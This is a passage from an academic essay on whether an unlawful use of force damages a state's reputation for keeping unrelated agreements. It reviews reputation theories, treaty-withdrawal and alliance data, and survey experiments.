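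Guzman had written that whether a new regime escapes blame for its predecessor depends heavily on the circumstances. Andrew Blandford went further in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, arguing that a change of government will rarely restore trust until the new leaders have built their own record, because domestic politics is often too complex and unpredictable for foreigners to interpret. He added that the real decision-makers in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had stayed much the same for long periods. He also drew on the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, who argued that governments tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they like to circumstances.

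This reply has force against Brewster and against Downs and Jones because it starts from the limits on information that they admitted. It is more convincing about closed governments than about democracies, whose elections everyone can watch and whose parties often campaign against each other's wars. The bias Mercer describes also depends on the observer having disliked the act. The victim and its friends will have disliked it, but a distant government that was indifferent to the attack has less reason to see it as a mark of bad character. Even Blandford accepted that when a breach clearly has a situational cause, such as a recession, others may draw no conclusions about subjects that the cause does not affect.

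Engle (2010), in *U.N. Packing the State's Reputation?*, objected to her statement that international law lacks central enforcement, citing UN peacekeeping forces and several international courts. He added that domestic laws also go unenforced without ceasing to be law, that some rules bind states whether or not they consent, and that cost-benefit analysis and game theory are no substitute for reading treaties and cases. By his own account, he was responding to "cursory statements", mostly in her introduction. He did not address her argument about reputation, and none of his points shows that governments bear the long-term cost of a breach, that observers blame states rather than leaders, or that the theory can be tested.

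Two of Engle's points are, if anything, reasons to expect less spillover. He described the WTO's dispute settlement system as a central, almost judicial mechanism. A country that can take a trading partner before such a body has less need to trust that partner's promises, so the partner's attack on another country should worry it less. He also noted that some obligations are owed to the whole international community and that any state may enforce them. Third countries that sanction an invader may be enforcing such an obligation by punishing its breach, which they could do without losing trust in the invader's other promises.

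### Which promises would an unlawful attack affect?

To apply the same-cause condition to a use-of-force violation, observers have to ask what made compliance unacceptable to the state. Suppose a state unlawfully bombs a rival's weapons laboratory because it fears what the rival will build there. Its credibility is most at risk in agreements that the same fear could lead it to break. These include a ceasefire with the rival, an assurance that the rival will be safe if it gives up the weapon (or, in a newer setting, limits an AI program), a non-aggression pact with another neighbor that is working on something similar, and a treaty limiting the attacker's own missiles.

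Governments have other reasons for breaking agreements on tariffs, fishing quotas, double taxation and air safety. A government breaks a tariff agreement because an industry is losing jobs to imports, and fear of a rival's weapon doesn't make it more or less likely to do so. The theory therefore predicts little or no change in trust in these agreements, even among governments that strongly condemned the attack.

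Some agreements are partly commercial and partly about security. A state that attacked one country out of fear might cut off gas to another for the same reason, despite a long-term contract. Sales of enriched uranium or advanced computer chips raise the same worry. Buyers in these agreements have reason to hedge, especially if they have poor relations with the attacker.

A long war also uses up money, fuel and shipping, and a government short of all three may restrict exports or fall behind on its debts. Downs and Jones presumably had this partly in mind when they called security central. Trading partners would then be right to doubt some of the attacker's promises, but they would have the same doubts about a country fighting a lawful war of self-defense. The doubts should also fade when the war ends. Researchers who found trade partners growing warier of an invader would have to compare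 it with states that fought lawfully before attributing the change to the violation.

The value condition is harder to apply. It depends on how much the attacker valued complying with the ban on force toward this particular victim, even though lawyers rank the ban among the gravest rules. If the victim was an old enemy with which the attacker had little trade and no treaties worth keeping, the attacker gave up little. Its allies and main trading partners then have no more reason to worry than the Germans had over Haiti. A small neighbor that matters as little to the attacker as the victim did has reason to worry, but mostly about being bombed. Observers could draw a wider lesson if the attacker had struck a valued partner, since they would know that its fear could override a relationship it valued highly. They would then have reason to doubt any security promise that the attacker values less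 and that the same fear could lead it to break.

The theory was developed for treaties and is harder to apply to the use of force because it treats breaches as ordinary events. Trade negotiators expect their partners to break the rules in bad years, so they write mild penalties. The UN Charter makes no such allowance for an invasion. Observers who believe that normal governments do not launch unlawful attacks may take one as evidence of a government's character and look no further into its causes.

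That reaction is most likely when the attacker has no other record to judge it by. If a junta seizes power and invades a neighbor within the year, a fisheries ministry on another continent has reason to hesitate, because the invasion is nearly all it knows about the new rulers. The ministry has much less reason to hesitate over an established state that has honored its fishing agreements for decades, through several earlier wars. An elected leader whom others see as a sharp break with the country's past falls between these two cases. Downs and Jones's exception suggests that the leader's breach would damage trust on many subjects, and Brewster's argument suggests that much of the damage would end when the leader left office.

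## What does an unlawful use of force tell other states?

An unlawful attack shows other governments that a state will kill people abroad to get its way and that the law did not stop it. They couldn't learn this from a trade dispute, but theories about a state's reputation for compliance treat the attack as a broken promise, like an illegal tariff with graver consequences.

### Three inferences from one strike

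If a government bombs a rival's missile factory and hardly anyone abroad thinks the strike was lawful, observers may infer that the attacker is more likely to break its other commitments. They could infer the same from an illegal tariff. How far they extend the inference depends on whether they think a state has one reputation or separate reputations for different kinds of commitments.

Other states may also infer that the attacker is willing to use force. They could learn this just as well from a lawful war. Britain showed in 1982 that it would fight for the Falkland Islands after Argentina invaded them.

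Only an unlawful use of force gives other states reason to infer that the law will not restrain the attacker when it feels threatened. Breaking a tariff agreement shows only that a government puts an industry's profits above a trade rule, and fighting a lawful war does not require a government to choose between obeying the law and acting on its fears.

This last inference matters most to states that might come to fear the attacker. A neighbor that is expanding its missile force has reason to worry, even if it has always found the attacker an honest trading partner. A distant country that sells the attacker coffee can believe that the attacker would ignore the law in a crisis and still renew the contract on the same terms. Governments' responses may show which inference they drew. A government that doubts the attacker's word in general should ask for guarantees in its commercial agreements,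 while one that fears an attack will buy air defenses and look for allies.

### Threats and assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if its target believes that complying will keep it safe. People have no reason to obey a gunman who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" if they expect him to shoot them anyway. A coercive threat therefore needs an assurance that the other state won't be harmed if it complies. An unlawful attack can make a state's threats more believable while making other states doubt its assurances.

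An invented example shows how the two effects combine. State A threatens to bomb state B unless B closes a weapons program. The program is worth 40 to B, and being bombed is worth −100. B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A will attack if the program continues, and a 5 percent chance that A will attack even if B closes it. B's expected value is 40 − 50 = −10 if it continues and −5 if it closes the program, so B closes the program.

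Now suppose that, before B decides, A unlawfully bombs a third country that was not about to attack anyone. B raises its estimate of the chance that A will attack it to 80 percent if it continues the program and 45 percent if it closes it. Continuing is now worth 40 − 80 = −40 and closing is worth −45, so B keeps the program even though it fears A more than before.

B gives up its program only if doing so lowers its estimated probability of being bombed by more than the program's value divided by the harm of being bombed, which is 0.4 here. The attack raised B's estimates of being bombed both if it keeps the program and if it gives it up, but the gap between them narrowed from 0.45 to 0.35, so B no longer complies. If B had raised the second estimate only to 10 percent, the gap would have grown to 0.7 and the threat would have become much more effective.

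The effect of an unlawful attack on other states depends on whether they think the victim could have avoided it. Under the UN Charter's ban on force, each member in effect assures the others that they can normally stay safe by not attacking anyone. A preventive strike badly damages that assurance because the victim is attacked for what it might do later. Other states with similar weapons or laboratories then can't tell what behavior would keep them safe.

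An unlawful use of force does not always involve a weak assurance, though. An attacker might make a clear demand, strike illegally when the victim refuses, and stop as soon as the victim gives in. Observers could then reasonably conclude that the attacker keeps its bargains even though it ignores the Charter.

### States that combine against a threat

Guzman inferred that international law has little influence on war and armaments, where the stakes are much higher than the value of the few treaties a violator might lose. In *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, Blandford replied that a violator faces worse consequences than lost treaties. Other states may see it as a threat and form alliances against it, build up their own arms, or refuse it informal help such as UN votes, bases and overflight rights.

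He called a breach of a security commitment a "security threat focal point". Schelling used "focal point" for a clue that lets people coordinate because each expects the others to follow it. His example was a bystander who steps into a jammed intersection and starts directing cars. The bystander has no authority, but drivers follow the signals because doing so clears the jam.

Governments that are each somewhat worried about a rival often disagree about how dangerous it is and who should pay to resist it. A clear violation gives them all the same event to react to. Blandford also argued that a violation draws attention to the act and suggests that the violator no longer accepts limits it had agreed to. In his view, lawful force can still alarm other states, but much less, other things being equal.

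The argument builds on the political scientist Stephen Walt's theory that states ally against threats, not simply against power. Walt argues that a state looks more threatening if it is strong, nearby, equipped for attack and apparently aggressive. Whether a state obeys the law mainly affects how aggressive it appears, since other governments can observe its military strength but have to infer its intentions.

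Blandford tested the idea on a century of conflicts. In 1907 the British diplomat Eyre Crowe tried to work out how to tell peaceful German expansion from a bid to dominate Europe, but few rules then limited arms or war, so he had no clear line to judge by. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, its breach of Belgian neutrality appears to have persuaded the British cabinet to enter the war, which surprised the Germans.

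Between 1933 and 1938, Germany rearmed, sent troops into the Rhineland and occupied Austria, all in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Britain and France complained but did little. Blandford says this was because many western Europeans already thought the treaty too harsh. After Germany broke the Munich Agreement in March 1939 by occupying the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain promised to defend Poland.

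In 1946, President Truman asked his counsel Clark Clifford to review how well the Soviet Union had kept its agreements. Clifford and his assistant George Elsey listed fifteen agreements that they said the Soviets had broken in whole or in part. They concluded that Moscow was preparing for an eventual conflict and recommended forces strong enough to confine the Soviet Union. Clifford later said that their memorandum contained the seeds of the Marshall Plan and NATO.

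### Does the law add anything to the fear?

These cases show states combining against violators, but the effect of the violation is hard to separate from the effect of the danger. In 1914 the German army was also advancing toward the coast opposite Britain. In 1938 the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, still distinguished Germany's support for ethnic Germans abroad from a desire for conquest. The occupation of Prague showed that Hitler wanted to rule other peoples too, and Britain could have learned that from the occupation even without the Munich Agreement.

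The Soviet case is more helpful because Truman asked specifically about broken agreements, and Elsey thought Truman was making too much of them. But most of the disputes concerned elections, occupation arrangements and troop withdrawals, not attacks on other countries. The historian Melvyn Leffler argued that the Americans, too, had kept some agreements and disregarded others, though he accepted that the Soviet refusal to allow free elections was a clear violation. American officials may have listed Soviet breaches partly to support a conclusion they had already reached.

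Actual uses of unlawful force give Blandford weaker support. The Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 came after NATO had formed, so they could have strengthened the alliance but not caused it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had used force illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and America's main alliances survived.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many lawyers considered illegal, no hostile alliance formed against the United States. Turkey and Saudi Arabia denied it bases or transport rights, and other governments coordinated their diplomacy against it, which political scientists call "soft balancing". Blandford attributed the mild reaction to America's distance from the other major powers, its long record as a benign ally, the complexity of the legal questions and the lack of a rival superpower to join. Each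 explanation is plausible, though only the complexity of the legal questions concerns the law, and a theory with so many exceptions is hard to refute.

Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 fits the theory better. The violation was clear, and President George H. W. Bush cited it as he led a broad coalition to reverse the invasion. But Iraq had also put an army on Saudi Arabia's border and taken a large share of the world's oil, so governments had other reasons to join.

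Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 allow a rough comparison. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO within three months of the full-scale invasion, which is the kind of consequence Blandford predicted. Neither had applied after the 2014 annexation of Crimea, which most international lawyers also considered illegal. This suggests that the scale of the force mattered more than its illegality, although the second violation may also have confirmed suspicions that the first had raised.

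Blandford's argument shows that unlawful force can seriously harm the attacker, but not that it leads other states to distrust the attacker in unrelated agreements. A government that refuses overflight rights or votes against the attacker at the UN may be doing so to limit the attacker's power rather than because it doubts the attacker's word.

### How a legal justification changes the inference

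Governments that use force nearly always offer a legal reason. Before Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the party leader János Kádár announced a rival government and asked them to intervene. Moscow apparently planned a similar request from Czechoslovakia in 1968 but could not form a government to make it. Most states had rejected the claim that Hungary invited the troops, but Soviet leaders evidently still thought a legal excuse was worth arranging.

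The effect of a justification depends on whether observers accept it. If they agree that the state acted in self-defense, they learn that it will fight but not that it breaks the law. If they think the claim is insincere, they can still draw all three inferences, and they may also trust the government's other statements less.

Other states may think that the government sincerely believes its legal argument for using force, even if they consider that argument wrong. They then have less reason to expect it to break promises on other subjects, since it thought it was keeping its promise on the use of force. But they have more reason to expect further strikes, because the government believes the law allows them.

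Zimmermann (2025) argued in *Self-Presentation in International Law* that legal texts often allow several readings and that states choose among them partly to win approval from audiences they care about. A government can change a policy whenever it likes, but a legal reading applies to every state and is harder to abandon, so adopting one reveals longer-lasting views about how states should behave than a policy does.

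Zimmermann's main example is Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, who urged the Obama administration to accept that two human rights treaties bound the United States outside its territory. Koh said this would require little change in practice. But as long as Washington treated humane conduct abroad as a policy rather than a legal duty, others could say it might drop the policy at any moment. In 2014 the United States changed its reading of the Convention Against Torture, but it has kept its narrow reading of the other treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

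Zimmermann wrote about human rights and self-determination, and he called his examples anecdotal. If his reasoning also applies to force, a state's legal justification for a strike can sometimes worry other states more than the strike itself. A government that calls a preventive strike a one-time exception made in desperation leaves the rule against such strikes in place, while one that says the law permits them claims a right to strike again. In 2002 the Bush administration's National Security Strategy called for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to modern enemies. Blandford compared the strategy to the Brezhnev Doctrine of 1968, which claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger, because each seemed to make breaking a basic rule official policy.

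The argument works best where the law is unsettled, such as on how imminent an attack must be to justify self-defense. No reading of Article 51 would have made the annexation of Kuwait look like self-defense, even if legal texts generally leave interpreters a choice, as Zimmermann thinks.

### An experiment on excuses

Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, tested how much a government gains by answering an accusation. In May 2020 they surveyed 2,529 people in the United States. Each respondent read about a hypothetical American government in 2025 that an expert body had found in breach of a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. In the trade version, the government had imposed tariffs. Each respondent later read a second case on a different subject.

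Some respondents read that the government had apologized or promised to follow the rules more closely, which Morse and Pratt call atonement. Others read that it had fired a low-level official for the breach, or had attacked the treaty system, either by putting American interests first or by denying the expert body's authority. A control group read no response, and another group learned that a later review had cleared the government.

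Atonement was the most effective way to persuade people that the government would obey the law in future. More than 60 percent of the control group thought further violations were likely, compared with 45 percent of those who read an apology or a new commitment. When the government attacked the treaty system, respondents' belief that it looked out for its citizens rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but they also expected more violations than if it had stayed silent. Blaming an official moderately improved the government's image in every respect. All the responses increased support for the government, and being cleared increased it most.

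The results varied little across torture, trade and chemical weapons, but Morse and Pratt did not ask about military force. Their respondents were Americans judging their own government, and they were given no rebuttal from an opposition party or foreign critic. Morse and Pratt also did not test governments' usual reply after a strike, that the law allowed it.

Still, in the experiment, the reply that best convinced Americans that the government was on their side also led them to expect more violations. This suggests that a president who says national interests come before the law may gain votes while making his assurances to other countries less believable, since foreign governments hear the same speeches and have less reason to welcome them.

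### Why allies and rivals can read the same act differently

A claim of self-defense is most likely to divide observers when the rule is disputed and the evidence is secret. An attacker may say its intelligence showed that it would be attacked within days, and other governments may have no way to check. The Security Council could settle the question politically, but the attacker or an ally protecting it may hold a veto. Governments then tend to rely on what they already believed about the attacker.

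Mercer gave the example of President Reagan's reactions to two airliner shootdowns. When the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Reagan called it an act of barbarism typical of Soviet society. When the US Navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, he blamed circumstances. Reagan already thought badly of the Soviet military and well of the American one, and he interpreted each shootdown accordingly.

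Allies and rivals can also disagree without bias because they face different risks. Walt found that during the Cold War, the Soviet Union's power and interventions alarmed the rich countries near it, while American interventions alarmed poorer countries in the global South. A West German official could have considered an American intervention in Latin America illegal and still reasonably concluded that it posed no danger to West Germany. Similarly, NATO members mostly saw the 1999 bombing of Serbia as a way to stop atrocities, while Russia saw an alliance of its former enemies using force without the Security Council's consent.

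These divisions weaken the focal point that Blandford described, because a violation helps states coordinate only if most of them recognize it as a violation. A doubtful legal argument can therefore help an attacker even if it convinces none of the attacker's rivals, because it may give the attacker's friends a respectable reason to stay out of an opposing coalition.

The same argument can also reassure some governments and worry others. The State Department described the 2026 campaign against Iran as part of a conflict already under way. A government that has never fought the United States could accept that description and feel no less safe. A government with an old, unsettled conflict with the United States might conclude that Washington could cite that conflict to justify an attack without new provocation.

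## What do the records of treaties and alliances show?

The UN Charter requires governments to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them along with the dates when states joined or left. Researchers can therefore check whether a state that abandons one commitment finds fewer partners for its next ones. The main studies cover states that withdrew from treaties, broke alliances or backed down in disputes, but none of them measures unlawful force.

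### When a state leaves a treaty

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023, *American Journal of Political Science*) covers 2,579 multilateral treaties, the 74,255 ratifications that states made between 1945 and 2010, and 1,430 withdrawals. Schmidt excluded cooperative withdrawals, such as governments leaving the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade because the WTO had replaced it, and kept the 572 cases in which one state left while the others still had to comply. Because one withdrawal often encourages others, the main analysis covers only the first from each treaty, 222 in total.

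For each exit, Schmidt took the treaties the leaving state already belonged to and counted how many of them each other state joined each year. For example, Canada ratified four treaties in 1975 that the United States had already ratified, so its count toward the United States that year was four. The study compares these counts before and after the exit, both for states that belonged to the abandoned treaty and for states that did not.

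Schmidt gave a simplified example. State C leaves a treaty that includes A and B but not D, E, F and G. A and B joined an average of 1.5 treaties with C before the exit and 0.5 afterward, a fall of 1. The average for the four outsiders fell from 1 to 0.5. Something other than the broken commitment presumably caused the outsiders' fall, and it would have affected A and B as well. Subtracting the outsiders' fall from the members' fall leaves 0.5, the estimated effect of the exit on members. In the actual analysis, Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had similar power, trade and levels of democracy, and that had been joining treaties with the leaving state at a similar rate.

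In the year of the exit and the six years after it, members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the leaving state, relative to non-members. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and 9.8 percent four years after. The published article and the conference manuscript that describes the method in detail give the same overall figure. An average treaty has about 25 members, and before an exit each of them joined about 2.1 treaties a year with the state that was going to leave. At that rate, they would together have made 368 ratifications over seven years, and the exit would have prevented about 29 of them. The loss is modest, but members were still joining fewer treaties with the leaving state ten years after the exit.

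Non-members did not change their behavior.

Schmidt also checked whether members were already drifting away from the leaving state. When the analysis dated the exit two years too early, no significant fall appeared before the real exit. Another possible explanation is that the leaving state lost interest in treaties generally, and it did join fewer after its exit. But it did not cut back more with members than with non-members, and the main count includes only treaties it had already joined, so the fall in that count came from other states' decisions.

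### Why outsiders' indifference matters

Schmidt concluded that states learn mainly from their own dealings with each other. Members of a treaty see a withdrawal as a rejection of a shared commitment, have to defend the treaty in public, and bear any losses the withdrawal causes. On the single-reputation view, a withdrawal that shows a state is unreliable should make governments outside the treaty more cautious too, because withdrawals are public and outsiders can learn of them as easily as members can.

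Reactions to the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 illustrate the difference. Iran's president claimed that the United States had destroyed mutual trust, and the other parties expressed disappointment. Japan, which was not a party, mainly worried about whether the deal would survive. Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, regretted the decision but noted that President Trump had long promised it. Turnbull's remark also fits Guzman's theory, since an exit promised so far ahead was no surprise.

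Schmidt found a larger effect for treaties that had 20 or more members. If the gap between members and non-members existed because outsiders paid less attention, it should instead have been widest for small, obscure treaties. The effect was also larger when a major power left and when the treaty was the founding charter of an international organization.

All this counts against a pure reputation theory, in which everyone who hears of the act draws the same conclusion from it, but it is weaker evidence against other versions. Most treaties allow members to leave, and a state that leaves after giving notice has arguably kept its word, so on Guzman's reasoning outsiders had little to learn from the withdrawal. Outsiders also had another reason not to react. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, which identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, found that the states most prone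 to leaving treaties are often those most invested in global cooperation, such as Canada and Sweden. A government that avoided every state with a habit of leaving would lose some of its best partners.

The results are also consistent with a state having a separate reputation with each partner, a possibility that Guzman left open.

### Distrust or anger?

A fall in ratifications does not show why members pulled back. Schmidt looked for the reasons in one case, France's withdrawal in 1966 from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. President Johnson told American officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals, but they were angry. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked President de Gaulle whether his order for American troops to leave included those buried in military cemeteries. Senior American and West German officials then pressed France for larger concessions to punish it.

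Other countries saw an opportunity. Britain revived its bid to join the European Economic Community while France was estranged from the other members. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France, which suggests that the Soviet government had not concluded that French promises were worthless.

NATO members ratified fewer multilateral agreements with France from 1966. But the evidence about their motives mostly concerns anger and bargaining, with little sign that anyone expected France to cheat on other subjects. In Downs and Jones's terms, their response was closer to retaliation than to lost trust. Their ratifications had returned to the old level by 1972, two years after de Gaulle died. This fits Brewster's argument that governments blame the leader and forgive the country, but the case seems unusual. Across all the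 exits, Schmidt found that the effect was similar whether or not the leaving state changed leaders.

### Which exits affected other subjects

Schmidt divided treaties into two groups by who is harmed when a state leaves. A state that leaves a trade or arms agreement can gain directly at its partners' expense, for instance by raising tariffs while theirs stay low. A state that leaves a human rights treaty mainly affects its own residents. Leaving an environmental treaty harms everyone a little, including countries that never signed it.

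Exits from economic and security treaties reduced members' later cooperation on those subjects and also on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties reduced later cooperation on those subjects too, but had a much smaller effect on economic and security cooperation. Even that smaller effect is doubtful, because members had begun to pull back before the exit. Schmidt believed this was the first statistical evidence that when a state ends its commitments on one subject, its cooperation on others is affected.

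The spillover result describes what happens after a state leaves an economic agreement. It provides very little evidence about security, because only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. Many treaties cover several subjects, as when a trade pact includes environmental rules. When Schmidt dropped treaties that belonged to both groups, the number of economic and security exits fell from 129 to 77, and the spillover became smaller.

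The published comparison also cannot show whether a state's conduct in security affects its trade agreements, the link raised most often in arguments about unlawful attacks. It puts economic and security treaties in the same group, so if a state left an arms treaty and then found fewer partners for trade agreements, that would count as an effect within the group rather than as spillover between groups.

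Schmidt also found that only two of the 222 exits broke the treaty's own terms. Britain gave four days' notice instead of the required three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees in February 2003, and China left the International Rice Commission without giving the required six months' notice. The data do not include states that stop complying without announcing that they are leaving. Schmidt reasoned that the study probably underestimates the damage from abandoning commitments, since the most flagrant cases are missing. That is plausible for broken treaties, but an attack might do a different kind of damage, and among different countries.

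Schmidt's theory is ambiguous about which countries should react to an attack, but the reading that fits it better implies little damage to agreements with uninvolved states. Read literally, the theory predicts that the whole world will pull back, because practically every state is a party to the UN Charter, the treaty that the attacker broke. But in the theory, members of a broken treaty react because the violation harms them and they have to take part in the diplomatic quarrel. Those reasons apply strongly to the victim, its allies and its neighbors, and hardly at all to a distant country that issues one statement and does nothing more.

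Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argued that a state's exit from a treaty pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty so that it survives, but also damages diplomatic relations, which hinders their negotiations with the leaving state on other matters.

### Backing down and new disputes

Statistical studies of armed disputes examine a state's reputation for resolve, not for keeping promises, but they do test how much a reputation formed on one issue, or with one opponent, carries over to another.

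The most relevant analysis uses records of 2,332 militarized incidents from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to wars. The researchers assumed that a state damaged its reputation if it backed down without using force and improved it if it fought and won, and that both effects faded over ten years. A state that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not done so for a decade, even after the researchers accounted for some states getting into more disputes than others. A state without a victory in the past ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

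These effects were weaker for other challengers and other issues. When the researchers left out the country to which a state had originally given in, the rise in the risk of a new challenge fell from more than 100 percent to about 60 percent. Backing down over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while backing down over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. A change of leader made no measurable difference. This pattern looks more like Guzman's ripples, in which reputational effects fade with distance, than like either a single reputation or completely separate ones. The researchers cautioned that their findings left open how widely reputations for other traits, such as honesty and reliability, apply.

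They also argued that historians had found few leaders citing an opponent's past conduct during a crisis because, by then, leaders have already absorbed the past into their view of what the opponent cares about. Before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Britain's behavior since the Suez crisis, and most recently over Rhodesia, that it would not respond with force. Someone who studied only the weeks after the invasion would have missed this. Similarly, if the minutes of trade talks never mention a partner's recent war, that is weak evidence that the war had no influence on what the negotiators were willing to sign.

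The dispute records can mislead in a discussion of lawbreaking. They count the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia as a victory, and so as a gain in reputation, but they don't show whether other governments still believed Soviet promises.

### Broken alliances

Alliances are a better test of a reputation for compliance because an ally that fails to join a war has broken a promise. Breaches are also common enough to study. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, cited research showing that governments honored their alliances in 74.5 percent of the cases that triggered their obligations.

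Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form another, and that past alliance behavior also affected the likelihood of disputes. Crescenzi and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, also found that governments consider a potential ally's record, and argued that they pay particular attention to how it treated countries similar to their own. This resembles Downs and Jones's argument that small states learn the most when a large state cheats another small one.

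Kimball and Alatassi doubted that violating an alliance does a state much harm. They took 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and found that 18 had been responsible for violating one. Of those 18, 17 formed another alliance after 1949, compared with only 31 of the other 42. But the test is crude because it counts any new alliance over more than half a century, a period that included the Cold War, which divided much of the world into blocs. A violator could have struggled for ten years to find an ally, or accepted worse terms, and still have counted as a success. Earlier research that they describe had also found that major powers were more likely to break their commitments, and major powers are the allies that other states most want.

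Breaches also differ in how much they reveal. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argued that a violation damages a state's reputation only if it helps others tell reliable allies from unreliable ones. Suppose that in calm years reliable states break an alliance 2 percent of the time and unreliable states 20 percent. An observer who initially thought both types equally likely would be 91 percent sure after one breach that the state was unreliable. If the rates rose to 30 and 50 percent in a general crisis, the observer would be only 63 percent sure, because many reliable states would be breaking their alliances too. These rates are invented, but LeVeck and Narang found that the records fit this pattern. States that broke an alliance in "harder times", when many others were doing the same, were more likely to gain new allies than states that broke one in easier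 times.

The online appendix to *How International Reputation Matters* contains unreliability scores that weigh each breach in this way. Malta and Mali each broke one alliance, but Malta's score is 81 for a breach in 1987, and Mali's is 6 for a breach in 1960. Across 4,794 country-years, states with higher scores were less likely to gain an ally, while a simple count of past violations mostly had no statistically significant effect. A score 50 points higher goes with about 40 percent lower yearly odds of a new alliance, although LeVeck and Narang rounded the estimate so heavily that the unrounded figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent. In a smaller sample that also accounted for outside threats, the relationship was weaker, and in one version it disappeared.

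According to a rough estimate in the same appendix, a state's chance of gaining an ally drops immediately after a single violation and then recovers gradually over about 15 years.

If other governments judge unlawful attacks in the same way, an attack in a peaceful decade should reduce trust in the attacker more than one launched while several powers are at war. That assumption goes well beyond what the alliance records show.

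### Worse terms instead of fewer partners

Lost trust does not necessarily lead to fewer agreements. In *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, Narang and LeVeck (2019) asked why governments keep allying with states that have let others down. They argue that governments spread the risk across several allies, as investors spread theirs across assets. If a state's only ally fails to help 40 percent of the time, the state fights alone in 40 percent of its wars. With three such allies whose failures are unconnected, the chance that none of them helps is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. Allies that face the same dangers may well fail together, so a careful government also looks for allies that are unlikely to be in trouble at the same time.

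The records fit this explanation. Unreliable states were more likely to end up in alliances with several members than in bilateral ones, and states that did sign bilateral alliances with them signed more such alliances. Narang and LeVeck also describe research by Michaela Mattes, who found that the later partners of unreliable states wrote more precise treaties, tied them to other issues and set up more military institutions to support them.

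This is some of the best evidence that reputations for compliance exist. These governments kept dealing with the unreliable partner but acted defensively, which Downs and Jones treat as a sign of lost trust. The evidence also exposes a weakness in studies that only count agreements, because a violator might sign as many treaties as before but face inspections, deposits and shorter terms because of its conduct. None of these would appear in Schmidt's ratification counts.

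All of this evidence links broken alliances to later alliances, though, not to agreements in other fields. A later book by Crescenzi separates reputations for conflict, which make crises worse, from reputations for cooperation and reliability, which make future cooperation more likely. An unlawful attack would clearly add to a reputation for conflict, but the alliance studies don't show whether it would also damage a reputation for cooperation and reliability.

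### Measuring violations directly

Dothan, Kovac and Spruk (2026) study unlawful force more directly in *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*. They collected 188 UN General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2023 on violations of international law, including invasions, and recorded how governments voted. They theorize that lawbreaking spreads between states. A law-abiding government that faces a dangerous violator may start to break the rules too, and governments with institutions like the violator's are expected to be more tolerant of the violation.

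Dothan and colleagues treat a vote for a condemning resolution as a sign that the voter complies with international law. But a vote commits a government to little, and it can condemn an invasion while ratifying a fisheries treaty with the invader. Their list of cases also needs checking. It names Turkey as the violator in a 1947 resolution on threats to Greece, though that resolution concerned Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia. It also includes Resolution 338 on the 1973 Middle East war, which the Security Council adopted, not the General Assembly.

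None of these studies measures how an unlawful attack affects the attacker's agreements on unrelated subjects. A researcher could try to measure this by counting, as Schmidt did, the treaties that other states joined with the attacker, before and after each attack that the General Assembly condemned. Almost every state is party to the UN Charter, so the researcher would have to compare countries close to the conflict with distant ones, or unlawful attackers with states that fought lawfully. Friendships between states influence UN votes, so the sample would miss some unlawful attacks by well-connected states. Bilateral agreements, including many gas contracts, arms purchases and trade deals, would be harder to include. Schmidt left out bilateral treaties because the records often do not show which side ended them.

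## What do survey experiments show?

Survey experiments measure trust more directly than treaty records, which show which agreements governments signed but not how much they trusted each other at the time. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story. If one group then trusts a country less than another does, the difference between the versions is the likely reason. The most relevant experiments concern mistreated prisoners, an arms buildup and a demand for territory. None of them tests whether an unlawful attack makes people doubt the attacker's promises on trade or fisheries.

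### A broken promise about prisoners

Matthew Dale Kim (2019), in *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law*, tested whether people who distrust a state on one subject also distrust it on another. In the autumn of 2016, 1,098 Americans read that South Korea, a U.S. ally, had promised in a security treaty with the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that an independent monitoring body had found South Korea violating the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces. Others read that it had treated such captives as the treaty required. Both groups then judged whether South Korea would keep a proposed new treaty against destroying historical artifacts and monuments in war.

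On a percentage scale, respondents who had read about the breach were 23.3 points less confident that South Korea would keep the new treaty than those who had read about its good record of treating prisoners. Part of that gap may exist because the good record raised confidence.

Kim told other groups of Americans about the same breach but asked about a different new treaty. Confidence was lowest for another treaty on prisoners. It was 4.7 points higher for the artifacts treaty, and a further 10.0 points higher for a trade agreement that would stop South Korea from imposing tariffs on some American exports. This is roughly the pattern Guzman's ripples would produce.

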